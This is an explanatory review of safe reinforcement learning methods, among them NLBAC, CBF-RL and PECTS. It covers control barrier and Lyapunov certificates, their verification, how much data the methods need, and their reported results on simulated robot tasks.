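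The same spacing also leaves larger gaps in higher dimensions. The furthest point from the centre of a cell is 0.09 away in 3 dimensions but 0.18 away in 13, so each sample needs twice the margin. Han and colleagues raised this objection in the LAC paper against an earlier method that checked the decrease condition on a grid using a learned model. If the policy visits only a small part of the state space, the check needs fewer samples, but they must still cover that part densely.

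BLAC's training objective does not provide the necessary margin, because a residual is zero even when the policy only just meets the condition. A designer could add one by requiring

h(x̂') ≥ (1 − η) h(x) + m

at every sampled state. For the Lyapunov condition, a fixed margin fails close to the goal, just as the fixed minimum rate μ in LSAC does. A sampling proof has to leave out a small region around the goal, and some other argument has to show that the system is stable inside it.

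K is difficult to obtain without a model. One can use a neural network's weights to calculate an upper bound on how quickly its output changes with its input, though this bound is often far too high. But g also depends on how the real system moves, and finite data cannot rule out a sudden change between two samples. When a robot's foot touches the ground, its velocity can change almost instantly, so no useful K may exist.

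*Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Robey, Hu and colleagues, 2020) uses this approach with a known control-affine model. It fits a barrier to safe demonstrations, with margins at the sampled states, and proves that the barrier is valid if the samples are dense enough and the functions have known Lipschitz constants. The model gives the effect of each action on the barrier, which expert data alone would show only for the expert's own actions.

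### Formal verification

Formal verification replaces samples with a calculation that covers every state in a region. A common technique divides the region into boxes and computes bounds on each side of the inequality. If the lower bound on the left side is at least the upper bound on the right side, the condition holds throughout the box. If not, the verifier splits the box and checks the smaller boxes.

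For the cart between 0.8 and 0.9 metres, the left-hand side, h(x'), is at least 0.095 and the right-hand side is at most 0.16, so these bounds don't settle whether the condition holds. Splitting the interval into ten equal parts is enough to show that it does. In the last part, from 0.89 to 0.90 metres, the left-hand side is at least 0.095 and the right-hand side is at most 0.088, so the condition holds by at least 0.007. The other nine parts have slightly larger margins.

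For neural barriers, the verifier also has to bound the outputs of the barrier and policy networks. When it finds a state that violates the condition, training can continue with that state added to the data. This search could find mistakes like the unsafe corner that the Lyapunov barrier actor-critic rated as safe, even if no trajectory had passed through it. It could also check whether a constraint holds at every state in a region, as required by the proof that NLBAC's safe set grows.

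The number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of state variables, but a verifier can use large boxes where the margin is wide. The verifier's main limitation here is that it needs a formula for x' to bound h(x'), and a replay buffer provides only individual values of x'. Model-free training can produce a barrier, but verifying it later requires a model.

The model can be learned from the buffer, but the proof then applies only to the learned model. It extends to the real system only if the constraint holds by a margin larger than the effect of any model error. At 0.9 metres, the cart satisfies the barrier condition by 0.015, so a position error of 0.02 metres could turn a verified action into a violation. The engineer therefore needs a limit on the model's error across the whole region, which again includes states that the buffer may not contain. Kushwaha and Biron list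 the validity of certificates under function approximation and distribution shift as the open problem for Lyapunov methods.

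## How much data do these methods need, and how many violations does collecting it cause?

Papers often discuss the environment steps, safety violations and computation involved in training under "sample efficiency", but a method can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose one method learns a task in 20,000 steps and violates safety on 1 per cent of them, while a slower one needs 200,000 steps but violates safety on only 0.05 per cent. The faster method needs a tenth of the data but causes 200 violations, twice as many as the slower one.

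In a simulator, crashes are harmless and steps run quickly, so the main limit on collecting data is computing time. On a physical robot, every step runs in real time and a single crash can end the experiment.

### Reuse saves steps, but violations become rare

An off-policy learner needs fewer environment steps because it uses each transition many times. If soft actor-critic (SAC) draws a batch of 256 after every step, a transition appears in about 256 batches on average before the buffer discards it, whereas PPO makes only a few passes over its data. An algorithm with a model and a hand-written barrier can also reuse the stored states to check the constraints for every new policy. The pendulum experiment suggested that the stability penalty in LSAC can also reduce the number of steps needed.

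Reuse cannot supply examples that the buffer lacks, however. A learned barrier needs violations to learn from, and a policy produces fewer of them as it improves. Suppose a buffer holds a million transitions, and the policy violates safety on 5 per cent of its first 100,000 steps and on 0.01 per cent of the steps after that. The full buffer contains about 5,090 violations, so a batch of 256 has 1.3 on average. After another 100,000 steps, new data have overwritten the early failures, leaving about 100 violations in the buffer and at least one violation in only about one batch in 40.

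When violations are rare in the replay buffer, the barrier network can stop marking unsafe states with little increase in its loss. NLBAC's learned barrier is zero at safe states and receives a negative signal D at violations. A network that outputs zero everywhere has a squared error of D² on each violation and no error elsewhere. If violations make up 0.01 per cent of the buffer, its average loss is 0.04 for D = −20 and one millionth for D = −0.1. If the barrier is lost this way, the policy may drift back towards an obstacle until new crashes restore it.

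One remedy is to change how the algorithm samples. Ju and colleagues train their safety critic on batches that draw a fixed share from a buffer of unsafe states, which distorts the probabilities it predicts. In *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) also keep separate safe and unsafe buffers, and give unsafe examples twice the weight in the barrier's loss. They did not run their method without the extra weight, so the effect of the weighting is unknown.

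Oversampling violations does less harm to a barrier trained as a value function of state and action. In a deterministic system, the same action in the same state always has the same result, so drawing that transition more often does not change the correct value. In a random system, oversampling does change it. If a gust blows the cart into the wall once in 100 tries, and the algorithm draws crashes 100 times as often as other transitions, about half the draws from those tries will show a crash.

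Another remedy is to give the learner a safety signal before a collision happens. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) point out in *CBF-RL* that rare collisions leave the policy with almost no reward signal about safety, so they add a reward that falls as soon as an action breaks the barrier condition. In their navigation test, this raised the success rate from 51.4 to 91.9 per cent. But the engineer has to supply the barrier used to compute the reward, so the method doesn't help with learning one.

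### NLBAC's model of the dynamics

The barrier-Lyapunov actor-critic (BLAC) starts with a nominal model, while NLBAC learns one from the buffer. Its neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE) is a network F that estimates how fast the state is changing. To predict the next state, NLBAC holds the action u constant and adds up the changes over one time step Δt:

x̂' = x + ∫ F(x̂(s), u) ds, for s from 0 to Δt

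An ordinary dynamics network learns how much the state changes between two recordings, so it can predict only in time steps of that length. For a cart moving at 0.5 m/s and recorded every 0.1 seconds, it learns that the position increases by 0.05 metres per step. A neural ODE learns the cart's speed, so it can also predict the position after 0.05 seconds.

NLBAC trains F on sequences of consecutive states and actions from the buffer. F predicts the later states in each sequence from the first state and the recorded actions, and training reduces the average error between the predicted and recorded states.

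F takes the action as an input, unlike BLAC's correction, which depends only on the state. F can therefore learn how strongly the system responds to control if the buffer contains different actions in similar states. An engineer who knows that the system is control-affine can build that into the network, as Zhao and colleagues did in two of their four tasks.

NLBAC predicts as many steps as the barrier's relative degree, the number of steps before an action affects the barrier's value.

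When the relative degree is 2, as for the cart controlled by acceleration, NLBAC applies the barrier condition twice. Let h₀, h₁ and h₂ be the barrier's values now and after one and two steps. The quantity h₁ − (1 − η)h₀ is the margin by which the system meets the ordinary condition. NLBAC requires this margin not to shrink by more than the fraction η at the next step, which gives

h₂ − 2(1 − η)h₁ + (1 − η)²h₀ ≥ 0

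when both fractions are the same. Suppose the cart is at 0.8 metres, moving at 0.3 m/s towards the wall at 1 metre, and η = 0.2. Its next position is 0.83 metres whatever it does, so h₀ = 0.2 and h₁ = 0.17. The margin is 0.01. With acceleration a, the position after two steps is 0.86 + 0.01a, so h₂ = 0.14 − 0.01a. The condition becomes

−0.004 − 0.01a ≥ 0

and the cart has to brake at 0.4 m/s² or harder. The residual now changes with the action, so the policy can learn to brake.

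Predicting only this far limits how much the model's errors can grow. Suppose each step enlarges the existing error by 10 per cent and adds at most 1 millimetre of new error. The total can reach about 3 millimetres after three steps, 98 after 25 and 443 after 40.

Many model-based methods take that risk by training the critic on long trajectories generated by the learned model as if they were real data. NLBAC trains its critics only on recorded transitions and uses the model only to compute the constraints. Its longest prediction, three steps of 0.02 seconds, covers 0.06 seconds. The barrier alone must therefore account for any danger beyond that, and if it rates a state as safe when a violation is already unavoidable, such a short prediction will not reveal the mistake.

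### Results on four tasks

Zhao and colleagues tested NLBAC on four simulated tasks:

- **Unicycle.** This is the task from BLAC's experiments, with relative degree 1.
- **Car following.** The algorithm now controls the fourth car's acceleration instead of its velocity, so the relative degree is 2.
- **PVTOL.** A quadcopter flying in a vertical plane has to reach a destination while avoiding obstacles and staying near a moving safety pilot. The actions change its thrust and tilt, which change its velocity and then its position, so the relative degree is 3.
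- **Quadrotor.** A quadrotor in a physics simulator has to reach a goal, avoid an obstacle and stay within set limits. There is no given barrier, so NLBAC learns one and predicts one step ahead.

Every algorithm trained for 200 episodes on the first three tasks and 1,100 on the last. The results cover ten random seeds for each task except the quadrotor, which has five.

Of the six baselines, SAC-RCBF is Emam and colleagues' filtering method, and LAC, CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian are the outside baselines from BLAC's experiments. MBPPO-Lagrangian limits total cost, as CPO and the other Lagrangian methods do, but it also learns a model and trains on trajectories simulated with it. The table gives the average reward, then the average safety cost, per episode over the last 50 episodes.

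| Method | Unicycle | Car following | PVTOL | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLBAC, given barriers | 692.6 / 0.00 | 185.3 / 0.00 | 1,498.5 / 0.66 | – |
| NLBAC, learned barrier | 663.7 / 0.51 | – | 1,498.6 / 0.28 | 259.3 / 0.09 |
| SAC-RCBF | 489.8 / 0.00 | 155.3 / 0.00 | 82.3 / 4.54 | – |
| LAC | −261.1 / 53.99 | 38.2 / 137.52 | −403.5 / 259,311 | 109.3 / 1,624 |
| MBPPO-Lagrangian | −198,574 / 6.61 | −0.2 / 295.46 | −27.1 / 6,310 | 90.1 / 1,835 |
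| CPO | 221.1 / 4.99 | 1.8 / 63.21 | −1,286.9 / 921,073 | 239.3 / 208 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | −17,659 / 3.48 | 13.5 / 233.39 | −800.5 / 508,446 | 60.7 / 2,084 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | −48,141 / 15.72 | 1.4 / 140.53 | −1,529.8 / 939,416 | 239.7 / 205 |

NLBAC had the highest reward on every task and a safety cost at or near zero. Some costs on PVTOL are enormous because the cost grows with the severity of a violation, and the state space is large enough for a quadcopter to fly far out of bounds. A few runaway flights could dominate the average, so the ratio between 0.66 and 921,073 is a poor measure of how often each method failed.

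The training budget also favours NLBAC, because CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian are on-policy methods and 200 episodes may be too few for them. The table is therefore a fair test of sample efficiency, but it doesn't show how well the baselines would perform with more training. On the quadrotor, with more episodes, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian earned about 92 per cent of NLBAC's reward, though their safety costs remained above 200.

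Describing the training curves, Zhao and colleagues claim that NLBAC has far fewer violations than the baselines "except for SAC-RCBF". By the end of training, the two had tied on the unicycle and car tasks, but SAC-RCBF did worse on PVTOL, where its low reward suggests that it seldom collected the 1,500 bonus for arriving. NLBAC's main advantages over SAC-RCBF are therefore that it earns more reward and doesn't need a good nominal model.

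NLBAC also took less computing time than SAC-RCBF. With given barriers, it trained in about 2 hours on the unicycle, compared with nearly 10 for SAC-RCBF, and in just under 3 hours on PVTOL, compared with nearly 27. Zhao and colleagues suggest that SAC-RCBF is slower because its safety layer has to solve a quadratic program. PPO-Lagrangian was much faster than either, training in 6 to 21 minutes. On the car task, it could have run about 28 times as many episodes in the time NLBAC took. Using more episodes to save computing time would be sensible in a simulator but not on a road.

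After training, Zhao and colleagues tested robustness by changing the systems, and included plain SAC as an additional baseline. They added a slope to the unicycle task and wind to PVTOL, and scaled the response to some controls by factors from 0.6 to 1.5. NLBAC kept its safety cost near zero throughout, as did SAC-RCBF. Its reward on the unicycle fell noticeably when the response to control changed. SAC earned high rewards but did not keep its safety costs low.

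### How much does the augmented Lagrangian help?

In an ablation, Zhao and colleagues replaced the augmented Lagrangian method with dual ascent, which has no squared penalty. They ran 15 seeds and tried five fixed learning rates on the unicycle, a linearly decaying rate on the car task and an exponentially decaying one on PVTOL. Dual ascent caused many more violations. The augmented Lagrangian method caused the fewest violations for most of training and eventually reached high rewards.

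The learning rate determines how long the policy can keep violating a constraint before the penalty outweighs the reward. In the earlier cart example, the penalty's weight has to reach 2 to stop a violation of 0.03. With a learning rate of 0.01, dual ascent needs about 6,700 updates to reach that weight. NLBAC uses its penalty coefficient c as the step size. If c also starts at 0.01 but grows by 0.1 per cent per update, the weight reaches 2 after about 2,000 updates. If c starts at 1, NLBAC needs 64 updates, about the same as the 67 that dual ascent needs with a learning rate of 1.

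The growing coefficient thus makes a bad initial choice less harmful and has little effect when the initial choice is good. NLBAC still needs tuning, because the designer picks the starting value of c and its growth factor. The published ablation varies the learning rate of dual ascent, and a stricter comparison would also vary those two settings.

### The model's share and the barriers' share

BLAC's experiments did not separate the model's contribution to safety from that of the hand-written barriers. NLBAC's learned-barrier results partly separate the two. On the unicycle, replacing the given barriers with a learned one raised the final safety cost from 0.00 to 0.51 and lowered the reward by about 4 per cent. On PVTOL, the learned barrier did slightly better on both measures. So the given barriers added little by the end of training on these two tasks.

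Zhao and colleagues note that a learned barrier can lead to more violations early in training because it starts from random weights. A barrier specified in advance is correct from the start, although the model that predicts the next state still has to be trained.

The learned model's contribution is harder to identify, because every version of NLBAC uses one. A learned model is not sufficient, since MBPPO-Lagrangian has one and still performs poorly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that its limits on total cost and its use of imagined trajectories may explain the poor results, but NLBAC differs in both respects, so comparing the two methods cannot separate the effects of these differences.

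SAC may also explain the gain. NLBAC builds on it, whereas the four baselines that limit total cost build on PPO or related on-policy methods. SAC alone earned high rewards in the robustness tests, so off-policy learning may account for much of NLBAC's advantage in reward, and the constraints for its safety.

Running NLBAC with and without its neural ODE on the same tasks would directly measure what the model contributes. The version without it could evaluate the barrier network at the recorded next state with the current policy's action, as LAC does with its Lyapunov function. This is possible because NLBAC's implementation gives the network both the state and the action as inputs, although its theory defines the barrier on states.

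### Collecting data without violations

Methods that aim to prevent violations during training need some knowledge of danger at the start:

| Method | Dynamics | Barrier | Also needed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-RCBF | Nominal model, with a learned correction | Given | – |
| Luo and Ma | Learned | Learned | Specified safety regions |
| CBF-RL | Simplified model | Given, with its gradient | Safe starting states |
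| PECTS | Learned | Learned | A safe starting state and a sensor that labels nearby states |

*Learning Barrier Certificates: Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Zero Training-time Violations* (Luo and Ma, 2021) aims to avoid all safety violations during training. Its method learns a barrier and a dynamics model together. According to Kaypak and colleagues, someone has to specify the safety regions in advance. The learner can therefore identify unsafe states without visiting them, even when the buffer contains few violations.

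#### Filtering during training

CBF-RL needs a barrier from the engineer and a simplified model of the robot, such as the velocity of its body. During training, it corrects each action before the simulator executes it. Let v be the velocity the policy proposes. The filter requires

∇h · v ≥ −αh

where α is a positive rate. If v fails, the filter makes the smallest change that satisfies the inequality. With only one constraint, a short formula gives the answer, so there is no optimisation program to solve and the filter can run in thousands of simulations at once.

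For the cart at 0.9 metres, with the wall at 1 metre and α = 2, the condition limits the velocity to 0.2 m/s. If the policy proposes 0.5 m/s, the filter executes 0.2 m/s. The policy also loses reward in proportion to two terms. The first is the shortfall in the condition, which is 0.3 here. The second grows with the size of the correction and is at most 1. With Yang and colleagues' setting for the navigation task, this second term is also about 0.3.

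The inequality comes from continuous time, but the simulator advances in discrete steps. Yang and colleagues prove that, for a system whose action is its velocity, h stays above the usual geometric lower bound minus an error term that vanishes as the time step shrinks. The result therefore allows h to fall slightly below zero at any fixed step size. The proof also assumes that the simulated system stays within a bounded set.

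They trained four versions on a two-dimensional navigation task, each in 4,096 parallel simulations. The versions with a filter had no safety violations during training and converged fastest. The table shows how often each trained policy reached the goal in 1,000 random environments.

| Training | Filter on in operation (%) | Filter off in operation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward | 99.0 | 92.7 |
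| Filter only | 98.8 | 38.7 |
| Reward only | – | 91.9 |
| Neither | – | 51.4 |

When Yang and colleagues switched the filter off, the policy trained with a filter alone was worse than one trained with no protection. The filter had always replaced the policy's bad proposals, so the policy never experienced their results. The added reward corrects this by penalising those proposals.

With the filter off, the policies trained with and without it differed by less than a percentage point, which could easily be chance. The gap grew to about four points (91.7 against 87.6 per cent) when Yang and colleagues added random errors to the dynamics. So in this task, the reward accounts for most of the safety the policy learned, and the filter mainly prevented violations during training.

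They also trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot in simulation and then ran it without a filter. It walked around obstacles even when its velocity command pointed at them, and climbed stairs 30 centimetres high that a policy trained without CBF-RL could not. Any crashes during training would have happened in the simulator, so these tests show safer operation, not safer data collection on hardware.

CBF-RL uses PPO and has no replay buffer. If a filter were added to a method with one, the buffer would have to store the executed action for the dynamics model and, separately, the proposed action for the penalty. Suppose the policy proposes 0.5 m/s and the filter reduces it to 0.2 m/s. A model trained on the proposed action and the resulting movement will learn that the cart moves less than half as far as it really does.

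A perfect filter would prevent every violation, so the buffer would contain no unsafe examples for learning a barrier. This does not matter when the engineer supplies the barrier.

#### Learning about danger from a distance

PECTS, which Kaypak and colleagues introduced in April 2026, gets unsafe examples from a sensor instead of from crashes. At each step the sensor returns a set of nearby states, each labelled safe or unsafe. In the experiments, a simulated laser scanner with a range of 5 metres measures the surroundings, and the software checks whether the robot would hit anything at each sampled state. The robot can thus learn from several metres away that a wall is dangerous.

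PECTS learns its dynamics from recorded transitions with an ensemble of networks, each of which predicts a range of possible next states. At every step, it tries many action sequences in this model and looks for the one with the highest reward that satisfies

E[ h(x̂') ] ≥ 0.95 h(x̂)

at every predicted step. When a sequence breaks this condition, PECTS replaces its opening part with one from a safe sequence. If every sequence fails in five attempts, it ignores the reward and maximises the safety margin. It executes the first action of the chosen sequence, then plans again from the state it reaches.

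These plans cover 25 or 40 steps, many more than NLBAC predicts. PECTS can tolerate larger errors at the far end of a plan because it executes only the first action. Disagreement within the ensemble also shows where the model is unreliable, which NLBAC's single neural ODE cannot do. Zhao and colleagues propose ensembles as future work. PECTS needs more computation during operation because it searches for a plan at every step, while NLBAC only evaluates a policy network.

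Since the condition limits only the average of h, Kaypak and colleagues also bound the probability of leaving the safe set within K steps. The bound depends on 0.95^K times the current value of h, which is 28 per cent of that value for 25 steps but only 8 per cent for 50. In a test with a simulated car, an earlier bound stayed close to 1 throughout, too high to be informative. The new bound was near zero for 25 steps, but rose for 40 and 50 steps when the car came close to a wall. They calculated these bounds from the true distribution of the disturbances, which a learner would not know.

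Their experiments tested three simulated robots on two tasks each, following a circular path and reaching a goal. PECTS trained for 500 episodes and the model-free baselines for 5,000. Episodes on the circular path last 1,000 steps, so PECTS trained for 500,000 steps (about 3 hours of simulated time) and the baselines for 5 million (about 28 hours). Five trained policies then ran 200 episodes on each task. PECTS was the only method with no violations in any of the six tasks, and it reached the goal in at least 98 per cent of episodes.

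The closest baseline plans with a similar model and learns a safety classifier from the same sensor, but has no barrier condition. With the same 500 episodes, it was also completely safe on five of the six tasks, and 89.5 per cent of its episodes were safe on the sixth. It reached the goal less often, in 77.4 per cent of episodes with the car, compared with 98.0 per cent for PECTS. The model and the sensor together seem to provide most of the safety here, as a model and given barriers did in BLAC's tasks.

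The step count understates the data used, because each step also provides sensor labels for many states the robot never visits. For a robot controlled by acceleration, the labels also incorporate engineering knowledge about braking distance. The sensor's software enlarges the robot's outline by an amount proportional to the square of its approach speed, so it marks states as unsafe when the robot is moving too fast to stop. A barrier trained only on collisions would have to learn this from the data. Kaypak and colleagues list the reliance on complex sensor software as a limitation.

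PECTS could still violate safety while learning. Early in training, it often found no plan that met the barrier condition, so it maximised the margin instead. Kaypak and colleagues show that their method needs fewer steps, but they report safety only for trained policies and give no count of violations during training.
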